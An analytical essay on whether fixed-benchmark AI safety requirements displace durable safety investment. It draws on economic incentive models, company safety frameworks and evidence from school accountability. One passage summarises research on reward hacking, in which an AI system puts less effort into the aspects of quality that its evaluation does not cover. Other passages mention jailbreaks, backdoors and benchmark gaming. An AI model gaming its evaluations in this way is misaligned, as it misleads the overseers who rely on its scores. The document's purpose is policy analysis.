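# Do fixed-benchmark safety requirements displace lasting investment in AI safety?

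## What these requirements are and what they might displace

A fixed-benchmark safety requirement is a rule that an AI model must reach a set score on a specified evaluation before its developer can release it or keep it in use. Governments, AI companies and large buyers have written such rules or similar ones. Supporters say they set a minimum standard for the whole industry. Critics fear that developers will focus on raising scores, and that slower work, such as protecting models from theft or finding out why they deceive people, will get less money and attention than it otherwise would.

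A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, applied in the same way to each model. The items may be questions, requests the model should refuse, or tasks to carry out on a computer. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), a review of 210 AI safety benchmarks, explains that the format comes from computer science, where researchers reuse one fixed test set to compare systems.

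The pass mark is the lowest score that passes. Suppose a test contains 1,000 dangerous requests and the pass mark is 95 per cent. A model that refuses 951 of them passes and a model that refuses 949 fails, even if the first model's 49 mistakes are far worse than the second's 51. Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of 210 existing benchmarks distinguish between levels of harm, so most would miss this difference.

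### Where pass marks occur

A rule counts as a fixed-benchmark safety requirement only if it specifies an evaluation, states a score, and sets a consequence for release or use. Many rules that people call safety tests meet only two of these conditions.

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) is the clearest case among government standards, requiring at least 90 per cent of a model's sampled output to be free of listed risks. The European Union's AI Act requires "appropriate" robustness but gives no number. Turning such a phrase into a check can still introduce a pass mark. *Governance-as-Code* (2026), for example, proposes that each provider declare and justify its own pass rate, subject to a floor taken from a published benchmark or an official standard. An American executive order of June 2026 directs security agencies to build a classified benchmark,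 but according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, the score only determines which models the order covers, and developers choose whether to take part.

Companies also set their own release conditions, which are tests or safeguards they say they must satisfy before deploying a model. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) required its Grok models to lie less than half the time on an honesty benchmark and to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Ten months later, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) still required evaluation before release, but it dropped the numerical limits that made these fixed-benchmark requirements and left the final decision to an overall judgment of the evidence.

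Under many company policies, a high test score brings extra duties. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares twelve of these policies, lists capability thresholds among their shared parts. These are levels of dangerous ability, in hacking or biology for instance, at which the company must add protection. A developer trying to avoid those duties would want its model to do badly on the test, whereas with a pass mark it would want the model to do well.

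The remaining group is certification and purchasing rules, where the full combination is harder to find. AIUC-1 is a certificate for AI agents, which are systems that use a model to take actions on a user's behalf. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes quarterly "red-teaming" under the certificate, in which testers attack the agent to find its failures. *What is AIUC-1?*, by ElevenLabs, a company that sought the certificate, adds that the process produces pass and fail rates for each category of risk. These rates inform buyers, but they amount to a fixed-benchmark requirement only if an agent must reach a stated pass rate to get the certificate.

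The US government's purchasing rules also set no fixed passing score, leaving that to the government's discretion. A new contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, took effect on 19 October 2026, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. The government may run automated assessments of a language model for safety, truthfulness and bias, and may suspend its use at any time, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. An earlier draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have let the government use its own benchmarks and keep them secret. In May 2026 one advocacy group sought a firmer link between tests and sales, urging officials to withhold contracts from laboratories whose models fail a security review, according to the Miami Herald's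 *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*.

### Durable and test-specific work

Durable safety investment is work whose safety benefit outlasts one model and one test. It includes security, monitoring, better training methods and basic research. Test-specific work raises the score on the required evaluation but does little for safety outside it. The table compares some examples.

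| Safety problem | Test-specific work | Durable work |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for help with weapons | A filter tuned to the wording of known test questions | A training method that leads the model to refuse the same request in new words or another language |
| Lying | Penalties during training, only in situations that resemble the honesty test | Penalties across many unrelated situations, and research into why models lie |
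| Jailbreaks, meaning prompts that get round a model's safeguards | Blocking the attacks in the published test set | Watching live use for new attacks and repairing the weakness behind them |
| Hidden "backdoors", which make a model misbehave on a secret cue | Removing the particular cues that the test contains | Tools that search any model for unknown cues |
| Theft of the model | None, where the test consists of questions and answers | Security for the files that hold the trained model |

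The pair on lying has a counterpart in real training. xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) describes two ways to penalise bad behaviour, either in environments built to provoke it or through a general penalty applied over several environments. The general penalty is more likely to carry over to untested situations, but this is a guess from the design, and training in a narrow setting sometimes generalises well.

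In practice the columns overlap. A company may build a filter only to pass a test, and the filter may then stop a real customer from getting instructions for a nerve agent. China's standard suggests that developers use a bank of risky test questions to optimise the model, which could produce memorised refusals or a generally safer model. The distinction depends on how far the improvement extends beyond the test, whatever the developer's motive.

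*New Report*, issued in February 2026 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, or performance on the questions in the test, from generalised accuracy, or performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Suppose a new filter raises a model's refusal rate on the required test from 80 to 98 per cent. If the rate on fresh questions of the same kind rises from 80 to 95, most of the gain extends beyond the test. If it rises only to 82, most of the gain is limited to the test. Even a filter that generalises well might need rebuilding for the next model, so it could protect users today without being very durable. The two kinds of work are therefore better thought of as ends of a scale, and a single project can fall anywhere along it.

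### Three possible effects

A requirement can add to durable work. A developer that fails the test may hire researchers, discover that its training method is poor, and fix it. A requirement can also leave durable work unchanged, because the developer already passes or pays for the test-specific work with new money. And it can displace durable work by drawing staff, computing time or management attention away from it.

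In a small economic model, the same rule can do any of these things. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes a developer that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist firm that adapts it, for example for use in hospitals. Each can make the product safer. Safer products bring in more revenue, which the two firms share.

Suppose each unit of safety brings in revenue of 4, split equally between the two firms, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Each firm then earns 2 per unit and stops at 1 unit, where a little more safety would cost as much as it earned. Without regulation, the product has 2 units of safety, and the developer's profit is 2 × 2 − 1² = 3.

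Now let a regulator set a minimum that binds the specialist alone:

- A minimum of 1.2 changes nothing. The developer could stop investing and leave the specialist to reach 1.2 by itself, but its profit would fall to 2.4.
- A minimum of 1.8 lowers safety. If the developer adds nothing, the specialist must still reach 1.8, and can do so at a small profit. The developer now makes 3.6 instead of 3, and the product ends up less safe than it would have been with no rule.
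- A minimum of 2.5 raises safety to 2.5. The specialist cannot afford to get there alone, so the developer has to contribute, though only about a quarter of a unit where it used to contribute a whole one.

In the last case, the product is safer even though the developer's own investment has fallen. Anyone judging a requirement therefore has to be clear about whether they care about the product's safety or the developer's investment. The example holds the revenue split fixed. Laufer and colleagues also let the firms bargain over it, and found that the backfiring persists across a wide range of settings, but that suitable standards on both firms can raise safety and leave both better off. Their result is a theorem about idealised firms, with no data on real ones. It shows that a safety floor can reduce safety investment even when nobody cheats, because the model assumes that the regulator measures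 safety perfectly.

### Compared with what?

A requirement displaces durable safety investment when it reduces that investment below what it would otherwise have been. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the requirement, and simply comparing spending before and after it can mislead in both directions. Suppose a developer's annual spending on durable work rises from $20 million to $25 million after a requirement takes effect. If business growth would have raised spending to $30 million anyway, the requirement has displaced $5 million of work. If spending instead falls to $15 million in a year when a cash shortage would have cut it to $10 million, the requirement has added $5 million of work.

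For the same reason, a poor safety record under a requirement does not prove displacement. The developer may have been careless all along, and its record might have been worse with no test to pass. We also can't assume that an unregulated developer would have invested nothing. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which businesses that build on an AI model bear costs when it misbehaves, so its provider can charge them more for a safer one. How much investment this produces depends on the market, so the baseline level of investment without a requirement differs between developers.

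In April 2026 OpenAI's tests placed its GPT-5.5 model above a threshold it had set in advance, and the company responded with deployment safeguards and a "Trusted Access" programme. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) presents this as a threshold that worked, and contrasts it with Mythos Preview, a model from the rival developer Anthropic. Mythos fully completed the same hacking exercise in 6 of 10 attempts, against 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5, but crossed no threshold because Anthropic had no formal one for hacking ability. Yet Anthropic ran an early-access programme for Mythos too, as Tom's Hardware noted. The sequence of events is therefore consistent both with OpenAI's threshold having caused its safeguards and with the company adding them anyway.

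### The case for pass marks, and the worry

A pass mark appeals to regulators because everybody knows in advance what counts as enough. It can also be enforced cheaply, since a small office can run an automated test without rebuilding the developer's whole safety argument. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* similarly notes that automated tests in general may be particularly useful where time, expertise or resources are short, although they cannot meet every aim of an evaluation.

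A numerical score is also hard to dispute. A company that scores 88 against a pass mark of 90 has failed, even if its launch is next week and it argues its case well. An "overall judgment" leaves more room for argument, and so does an audit of procedures, which depends heavily on the auditor's skill and independence. The benefit of a fixed benchmark is probably greatest for the least careful firm. If that firm was doing almost no durable work, the requirement can displace very little, and even a crude filter may leave the firm's users better off.

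However, Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes a worse guide to what it was meant to measure once people have a reason to push it up. The economist Charles Goodhart saw this in monetary policy, where statistical regularities tended to collapse once officials used them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies the law to AI benchmarks. Developers can train on data that includes the test items or report results selectively, and the score then increasingly reflects these practices. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines the law for compliance as actors pursuing the metric instead of the outcome behind it. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) points out that a language model may refuse a harmful request in one wording but comply after a minor change. Such a model will pass a test that contains only the first wording.

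How much damage this does varies. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews mathematical results in which optimizing an imperfect measure stays useful, becomes useless or does harm, depending on how the errors in the measure compare with real differences in the goal. The top scorers are mostly the better systems if extreme errors are rare, but if such errors are common, the top scorers are mostly the systems with the largest errors, and choosing them can make things worse. Goodhart's law is therefore a reason to examine individual benchmarks, but not enough by itself to reject all of them.

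Some benchmarks are poor measures of safety even before anyone optimises for them. Yu and colleagues found that 81 per cent of the benchmarks they reviewed cover only risks that the designers had defined beforehand, which leaves unforeseen failures untested. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, an essay, argues that the company's honesty test has almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk from a misaligned model, meaning one whose goals conflict with its developers' intentions.

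Goodhart's law, which concerns the measure, is a separate claim from displacement, which concerns where effort goes, though the two often appear together in arguments about pass marks. A developer might have one engineer spend an afternoon blocking the known test questions. Its score would mislead the regulator and the public, but its durable research would continue as before. Another developer might respond to an excellent benchmark with honest work on the tested risk, but cancel a security project that no benchmark covers to make room for it.

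## Predicting how a developer will respond

A developer that faces a pass mark needs people and computing time for test-specific work, and it may or may not take them from durable safety work. This choice resembles one that economists have studied for decades, in which an employee divides effort between tasks when the boss can measure only some of them.

### The multitask model

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. The employer offers a fixed wage plus a bonus for each unit of measured output. The worker adds effort to a task until the bonus for another unit no longer justifies the extra effort. A bonus for one task therefore increases effort on that task and can reduce effort on tasks that earn no bonus. The paper's opening example is a teacher who is paid more when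 pupils do well on a test, and who may then spend less time encouraging curiosity and teaching writing.

One of their proofs concerns a builder who is renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. They assume that the job is worth nothing if the builder neglects these unmeasured things, and that an hour spent on speed is exactly as tiring as an hour spent on care. The best contract then has no bonus for finishing on time. Any bonus would lead the builder to put every hour into speed, because care is just as tiring and earns nothing. On a fixed wage, the builder has no reason to favor either speed or care and will do what the owner asks.

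This result assumes that the builder would do some work without a bonus, since otherwise there would be no care to lose. It also assumes that effort is interchangeable, so that only the total number of hours matters. In a more general version, the best bonus depends on how doing more of one task affects how hard the other is. It is smaller, and can be zero or negative, if the tasks compete for the same effort, and larger if one task makes the other easier.

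Holmstrom and Milgrom also considered a worker who uses a machine to make goods and ought to maintain it, though nobody can measure how well the worker does so. If the employer owns the machine, the best pay is again a fixed wage. If the worker owns it, a strong bonus for output is safe because the worker loses money when the machine wears out. By analogy, a pass mark should distract a developer less from lasting investment in safety if the developer itself would pay for a later accident than if it expects the public to bear most of the damage.

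### A worked model of a pass mark

Unlike a bonus, a pass mark gives no reward for points above it. A model with invented numbers illustrates how the same reasoning applies.

Let t be the amount of test-specific work and d the amount of durable work. True safety is d, and the benchmark score is t + a·d. The number a is the test's tracking, or how far the score moves when the underlying safety of the system changes. The developer values each unit of safety at v, perhaps because customers pay for it or because its staff care. Its costs are ½t² + ½d² + k·t·d, where k measures how far the two kinds of work get in each other's way. The developer therefore chooses t and d to maximise

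v·d − ½t² − ½d² − k·t·d.

If there is no requirement and k is zero or above, test-specific work adds cost without any benefit, so the developer does none. The developer adds durable work until the next unit costs as much as it is worth, which happens at d = v.

Now let the regulator require a score of at least S. If a·v already reaches S, nothing changes. Otherwise the developer has to raise its score, and it has no reason to go past the mark, so t = S − a·d. Putting this into the expression above and setting the derivative with respect to d to zero gives

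v + a·(S − a·d) − d − k·(S − 2·a·d) = 0.

The first two terms are the benefits of another unit of durable work: its value to the developer, and the test-specific work that it saves. The remaining terms are its direct cost and the effect of interference between the two kinds of work. Solving for d gives

d = (v + (a − k)·S) / (1 + a² − 2·a·k),

which holds as long as t is positive and d does not fall below zero. The table uses v = 1 and k = 0.5, so a developer with no requirement would do 1 unit of durable work.

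| Tracking (a) | Durable work at S = 0.5 | At S = 1 | At S = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 1.01 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

A pass mark of 1 cuts durable work in half when the test does not track safety at all. The loss is much smaller when tracking is 0.2, and when tracking is 0.5 the requirement increases durable work by a third. The break-even point is a tracking of about 0.29, so a fairly poor test can still avoid displacement.

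The effect of the pass mark's height also depends on tracking. Raising the mark reduces durable work when a is smaller than k, and increases it when a is larger. At a tracking of 0.2, pass marks between 0.2 and about 0.53 slightly increase durable work, and higher ones reduce it. This is because even the first hour of test-specific work disrupts the developer's durable work. If the developer is only slightly short of the mark, extending its durable work is the easier way to reach it. If it is far short, durable work alone would raise the score too slowly, so it turns to test-specific work. A regulator with a weak test might therefore do better with a low pass mark.

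If a and k are both zero, durable work stays at 1 however high the pass mark is. The test then wastes money but displaces nothing. If k is zero and the test tracks safety even slightly, a binding requirement increases durable work. If k is 1, hours are interchangeable, as they were for the builder. Durable work then falls to zero if the test doesn't track safety at all and the pass mark is 1.

The model assumes the developer always finds it worthwhile to pass the test and release its system. It also assigns no safety value to test-specific work, which undervalues a crude filter that stops some real misuse.

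### What tracking and interference mean in a laboratory

How well a test tracks durable work depends on the test and on the kind of work. A training method that works across wordings will raise the score on a refusal test, so a is high for that work. Security against theft doesn't change the model's answers, so a is zero for that work. A developer does both, and a single value of a would miss shifts between them. For example, a good refusal test might lead a developer to move staff from security to training research. Total durable work could then rise while the company became more vulnerable to theft.

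Interference, or k, arises mostly because the two kinds of work share experienced researchers, computing time and managers' attention. It is probably highest just before a deadline, when nobody can hire fast enough and the people who understand the model best are also the ones who can fix its score. Over a year or two, a company with money can recruit a separate testing team, which should lower k. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly found that an employer should give easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another. A compliance team with its own budget follows the same principle, although the two teams would still compete for computing time.

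Work on the test sometimes makes durable work easier, in which case k is negative. For example, a developer might build software to run thousands of test conversations, and its researchers might then use it to study deception. When k = −0.5, a developer in the model does 1.33 units of durable work without a requirement. A pass mark of 1 raises this to 1.5, even with a tracking of zero.

Tracking may decline as AI systems become more capable. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the multitask model to the AI system itself, treating the system as the worker and its evaluation as the employer's measurements. The system divides a fixed amount of effort among many aspects of quality, only some of which the evaluation covers. The paper proves that the system puts no more effort into any uncovered aspect than a system that fully shared its designer's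 goals would, and usually less.

They also considered agents that use tools. Testers have to check pairs of tools as well as each tool, because an agent can use two tools correctly and still combine them badly. If every pair matters, 10 tools create at least 55 things to check and 20 tools create at least 210, so an evaluation that doubled in size would cover only about half the share it covered before. Unless testers keep up as agents gain tools, a refusal benchmark written for chatbots will measure less and less of what makes an agent safe.

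Applying the proof to a whole company needs more care because the proof relies heavily on a fixed budget, where any effort added to a measured aspect must be taken from something else. That assumption fits a developer in the last month before a launch better than one that can raise another billion dollars.

### Releases that come faster than research

The worked model assumes that durable work helps immediately, but in practice such work can take much longer than the interval between models. Suppose a developer releases a model every three months and starts an eighteen-month research programme on the day of a release. That day's model and the next five (at months 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15) have to pass the test without help from the programme.

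The programme's tracking is effectively zero for each of those releases, even if its results would eventually raise the score a great deal. A developer that looks only at the next deadline would then behave as in the first row of the table. If the programme needs six units of work, a team doing one unit a quarter finishes it in eighteen months. If a pass mark of 1 cuts the team's pace to half a unit, the programme takes three years, and twelve releases go out before it helps.

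A patient developer might start a programme to improve its training methods partly because of the requirement, if the same test stayed in force long enough. Test-specific work may need repeating for each new model, but a better training method could raise the score of every model that follows. If the test stayed in force for five years, fourteen of the twenty releases in that time would come after the programme had finished.

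Whether a developer does depends on how confident it is that it will survive that long and that the regulator will keep the test. A company that has six months of cash left, or that expects next year's test to measure something else, will probably discount those fourteen releases almost entirely. Regulators have good reasons to revise a test, since models improve and old questions leak. But a developer that can predict how the mark will change may also try to influence it.

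### The ratchet effect

If a good result this year leads to a harder target next year, a firm has a reason to hold back good results. Economists call this the ratchet effect. *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) studied it in centrally planned economies, where managers and economists had long known of it.

Their model has a planner, a factory and two periods. The factory's productivity is either high or low, and only its managers know which. In each period, the planner offers a lump sum plus a bonus for every unit produced. A planner that knew the factory was highly productive could cut the lump sum until the factory gained nothing from its advantage. The managers of a highly productive factory may therefore produce as little in the first period as an unproductive one would, to get easier terms in the second. To get them to reveal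 the factory's productivity, the planner may have to offer a larger first-period bonus than would be best if there were only one period.

The effect arises because the planner learns from the factory's output and cannot promise to ignore it. Similarly, if a regulator cuts an electricity company's prices as soon as the company cuts its costs, the company has little reason to cut costs.

Something similar could happen with a safety benchmark if each year's pass mark were the best score from the year before. In a hypothetical case, the mark is 90, and a developer finds a training method that would take its model to 97. A score of 97 would bring in $3 million of extra sales, but it would also raise next year's mark and add $5 million to the cost of passing. The developer would be better off financially if it left the method out and released a model that scores 91. Users would then lose the benefit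 of durable safety work that the developer had already paid for.

A score that tracks safety closely doesn't prevent this and may make it worse, because the developer can then hide its progress only by leaving safety improvements out of the model. If the score barely responded to safety, the developer could make the model much safer without revealing anything. A requirement could therefore pass the tracking test in the worked model and still discourage safety work because of how the regulator revises it.

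The incentive to hold back is weaker in an industry with several strong developers. If a rival is going to score 97, a developer gains nothing by holding back and may lose customers. A developer far ahead might even welcome a higher mark, because its rivals would find it more expensive to meet. A regulator could also remove the reason to hold back by publishing its pass marks several years in advance and refusing to change them in response to results. It would then have to keep to that schedule even if the test turned out to be too easy. A pass mark that never changes creates no ratchet, but developers eventually pass it without trying.

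### When a safety floor backfires

The models so far describe one firm and its test. Recent theoretical work on AI regulation covers several firms and how a minimum level of safety changes what each spends. Its conclusions differ, mostly because of different assumptions about who pays for safety and when.

In the model by Laufer and colleagues, a specialist adapts a developer's general-purpose system, and the order of events matters. The regulator first announces its minimum safety requirement. The two firms then agree how to split the revenue, the developer builds its system, and the specialist improves it. If either firm withdraws, both earn nothing.

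Backfiring is provably possible in the model however the firms split the revenue, as long as each gets some of it. There is always a minimum on the specialist, slightly below the safety level the product would have reached without regulation, that makes the product less safe. A minimum at or above that level cannot make it less safe. When the firms have equal costs and split the revenue equally, the harmful range is between 75 and 100 per cent of the unregulated level. If the developer keeps only a tenth of the revenue, the range starts at 95 per cent, because the developer was contributing little to safety and saves little by stopping.

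Setting minimums for both firms can produce large gains. In one of the paper's examples, the product has a safety level of 0.5 without regulation. Requiring 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the finished product doubles its safety, and with an equal split each firm's profit rises by a third. The firms could not reach this outcome without regulation, which lets each rely on the other. Otherwise, once the developer had done its share, the specialist would earn more by stopping early, and the developer knows this.

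Laufer and colleagues also simulated firms that invest in both safety and performance, with a cost interaction much like k. When work on performance made safety cheaper and both firms faced a safety minimum, both exceeded it. When each kind of work made the other much more expensive and only one firm faced a minimum, the regulated firm specialised in safety and the other in performance.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* reaches a more reassuring conclusion about minimum standards. Its model has one AI provider and several competing businesses that use the provider's system, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. The businesses bear the cost of the system's mistakes. Safety training makes mistakes rarer, but additional training data helps less and less. The provider can pay for training that helps every business, and each business can pay for more training for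 its own chatbot.

In this model, imposing a minimum safety requirement on the businesses never reduces safety investment. If the requirement is below the level they would choose anyway, nothing changes. If it is above that level, the businesses make up the difference, and the provider invests at least as much as before.

A minimum requirement on the provider never reduces total safety either, but it can reduce how much the businesses contribute. For example, a business that wants 10 units of safety in total and gets 6 from the provider adds 4 itself. If the regulator makes the provider supply 8, each business adds only 2 and the total is still 10. Only a requirement above 10 makes the chatbots safer. Very strict rules could also lead the businesses to stop using AI or the provider to leave the market.

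The two papers therefore disagree about the effect of setting a weak minimum safety requirement for firms that adapt a model. Laufer and colleagues find that it can make products less safe, while *Market Incentives* finds that it has no effect. The later paper attributes the difference to the earlier one's quadratic costs, which rise with the square of the safety added, and to its simpler treatment of competition and bargaining.

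The timing of the bargain probably matters most. Laufer and colleagues assume that the firms agree on revenue shares before anyone invests, so a developer that stops investing still collects its share, and the specialist pays to reach the minimum. In *Market Incentives*, the provider builds its model before bargaining over its fee. If it has neglected safety, its customers must pay more to fix that, so they offer a lower fee.

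The backfiring would disappear, even with quadratic costs, if the developer built first and the firms then divided the profit left after the specialist's costs. Under a binding minimum, each unit of safety from the developer would save the specialist at least as much as that unit would be worth without a minimum. The developer would get part of that saving, so it would have no reason to invest less.

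Someone writing a requirement would therefore benefit from looking at the industry's contracts. A developer that sells access to a finished model at a price its customers can refuse is closer to the case in *Market Incentives*. A developer that has promised a partner a fixed share of revenue from a model it has not yet built is closer to the case Laufer and colleagues describe.

Neither paper includes anything like test-specific work, so firms in their models can raise a score only by making the product safer. A regulator with a poor benchmark could avoid the backfiring that Laufer and colleagues describe and still face the displacement in the worked model.

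### Whether competition helps

In *Market Incentives*, competition between businesses encourages safety. A business with fewer chatbot accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals, so businesses generally invest more in safety than would maximise the whole industry's profit. But more competitors also mean less profit for each business, and so less reason to invest. The provider may also invest too little, because it receives only part of the benefit its safety work gives its customers.

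Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that competition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) raises the risk of catastrophe. AGI means systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but slows the firm down. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed, and the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives is higher.

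Each firm also expects to benefit from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but the firms race anyway. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the economists work, explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win. The school adds that a firm can sometimes gain by credibly committing to go slower, because its competitors should then slow down too. Common rules might have a similar effect, which would give firms a selfish reason to support regulation.

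The disagreement with *Market Incentives* comes from who bears the loss when something goes wrong. A travel agency whose chatbot gives bad legal advice loses its own money, so safety is a competitive advantage. In the AGI race, everyone suffers from a catastrophe, but only the winner collects the prize. *Market Incentives* explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks, so each result could be correct for the kind of harm it describes. In the worked model, v should be higher for everyday errors that annoy customers than for catastrophes. A pass mark for everyday errors may therefore be able to displace a good deal of durable work, while one for catastrophic risk may have little to displace.

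Adding competitors does not increase danger in every model of a race. In *Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn 2025), the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes them less reckless. Firms in that model choose a single level of risky activity, whereas in the later paper they divide a budget between speed and safety. In the 2025 model, the most reckless competitor alone determines which levels of activity can last. If that is right, a requirement that restrained only that firm could change how all of them behave.

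None of these race models contains a benchmark, but *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* suggests what a useless one might do. Money spent on passing it would go to neither speed nor safety, roughly as if each firm had fewer resources. In this model, fewer resources always delay AGI, but their effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on the number of firms. When there are few firms, extra resources can make development safer, so a useless benchmark would probably make it more dangerous. When there are many, extra resources can increase the risk, and the benchmark could reduce it by leaving firms less to spend on the race.

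## What happened in schools and hospitals

In theory, a pass mark can increase or reduce lasting work, depending on how well the measure tracks the real goal and how much the work done to pass competes with lasting work. Schools and hospitals have worked under numerical targets for decades, and researchers have studied several of those targets using randomised trials or methods close to them. The most useful studies also measured outcomes the target did not reward, such as scores on a different exam, a pupil's adult earnings or a patient's survival.

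### Bonuses for teachers in Kenya and India

In 1998 a Dutch charity offered prizes to teachers at 50 primary schools in western Kenya, which it had picked at random from 100 schools in need of help. *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) compares these schools with the other 50. The prizes, such as suits and tea sets, were worth between 21 and 43 per cent of a typical teacher's monthly salary. Teachers won them if their school had the best or most improved average scores on the district's exams. Pupils who missed an exam were given a very low score, so teachers could not gain by keeping weak pupils away.

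By the second year, the prize schools were 0.22 standard deviations ahead on the formula that decided the prizes. A gain of 0.1 moves a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 54th. About two-thirds of the lead came from more pupils sitting the exams. The dropout rate had not changed, so teachers had got more of their existing pupils to take part. The rest came from higher marks, which rose by about 0.14 standard deviations on the government exams. The gain was close to zero on an exam that the charity set itself, which had no prizes attached and mostly fill-in-the-blank questions.

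Headteachers in the prize schools reported more test-preparation sessions, where teachers told pupils never to leave a multiple-choice question blank. About a fifth of teachers were absent on a typical day, but attendance did not improve, and teachers set no more homework than before. A year after the prizes ended, the prize schools no longer scored higher than other schools on the formula.

Most of this work was test-specific, but there is little sign that it displaced anything. Attendance, homework and dropout rates were no worse than in the other schools. One likely reason is that preparation sessions took place in the evenings, at weekends and in the holidays, so teachers could add them without cutting lessons. In the worked model's terms, tracking and interference were both low.

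However, the estimates are imprecise. The difference between the gains on the two exams is not statistically significant, and Glewwe and colleagues could not rule out moderate gains in real learning. They also point out that everyone knew the programme was temporary. A permanent programme might have given teachers a reason to invest in learning that takes longer to show up in marks.

A larger trial in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh had much better results. It covered 500 schools and about 55,000 pupils, according to *Teacher Performance Pay* (2009), a Marginal Revolution blog post on an early version of the research. Some schools got bonuses for individual teachers and some for the whole staff. Others got a block grant or an extra teacher with no conditions attached, and a control group got nothing.

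*Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) reported that after two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead of the control group by 0.27 standard deviations in maths and 0.17 in language. They also did better on questions that tested understanding, and in subjects that carried no bonus. The bonuses raised scores more than unconditional spending of similar value did.

It is hard to say why the two trials differed, because teachers in both held more preparation sessions and attendance didn't improve in either. Glewwe and colleagues suggest that the Indian teachers may have had different training, or that individual bonuses may be strong enough to change how people teach, while a share in a school prize is not. In the second year of the Indian trial, schools with individual bonuses began to outperform those with group bonuses.

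Their more sceptical suggestion is that pupils may have carried over test-taking skills, since some questions in the other subjects were multiple choice. A child who reads better can also follow a science lesson better. If that explains the result, work on the rewarded subjects made the unrewarded ones easier to teach, which is the opposite of displacement.

### Pass marks for schools in Chicago and Texas

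Neither trial used a pass mark for pupils, so a teacher could benefit from raising any pupil's score. Many American school systems instead judged schools by the share of pupils who passed. Those schools gained nothing by lifting a pupil from far below the mark to just below it. In Chicago, Neal and Schanzenbach found in *Left Behind by Design* (2010) that scores rose for pupils in the middle of the range, but not for the weakest. The target seems to have led teachers to focus on pupils who could plausibly pass.

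Other research on Chicago, reviewed by Glewwe and colleagues, found the largest gains in the skills that the high-stakes exam tested. Some schools also raised their scores by placing more pupils in special education. An estimated 4 to 5 per cent of the city's elementary teachers helped pupils cheat, and cheating increased after the exam became high-stakes.

The best evidence on lasting effects comes from Texas. *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (Deming, Cohodes and colleagues, 2016) followed 887,713 pupils who started high school between 1995 and 1999. The state rated each school by the share of its pupils who passed tests in reading, writing and maths. A school's lowest pass rate in any subject, for any large ethnic or income group, set its overall rating. A school rated "Low-Performing", the bottom category, had to undergo an evaluation that could lead to dismissals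 or closure.

To escape that category, a school needed 25 per cent of its pupils to pass in 1995, and the requirement rose by five percentage points a year to reach 50 per cent in 2000. A higher rating, "Recognized", required 70 per cent at first and 80 per cent later. Because both thresholds rose, pupils at the same school could be compared under different amounts of pressure. For example, a school that could expect 35 per cent of its pupils to pass was fairly safe in 1995 but at serious risk in 1997. Deming and colleagues adjusted for the pupils' backgrounds and earlier scores, then looked at what happened to them as adults.

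The table shows their estimates for pupils who had failed an exam in eighth grade, two years before the test that counted. Each figure is the difference between these pupils and similar pupils when the school was under no such pressure.

| Outcome | School at risk of "Low-Performing" | School close to "Recognized" |
|---|---|---|
| Attended a four-year college | +1.9 percentage points | −1.8 percentage points |
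| Earned a bachelor's degree | +1.3 percentage points | −0.7 percentage points |
| Annual earnings at age 25 | +$298 | −$748 |
| Newly in special education by tenth grade | −0.3 percentage points | +2.4 percentage points |
| Advanced through high school maths | +0.07 courses | −0.11 courses |

The same test therefore helped weak pupils in some schools and harmed them in others. Deming and colleagues argue that schools chose the easiest way to get a better rating, which depended on how many pupils had to improve.

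Schools at risk of the bottom rating had an average of 212 pupils in a year group, and only 56 per cent had passed eighth-grade maths. To meet the target, these schools had to teach large numbers of pupils better. Schools close to the higher rating had an average of 114 pupils, and 84 per cent had already passed. Excluding a few weak pupils' scores could be enough to earn the higher rating, and the scores of pupils in special education did not count. In those schools, a weak pupil's chance of being newly placed in special education more than doubled. When Deming and colleagues controlled for special-education status, the harm to weak pupils disappeared.

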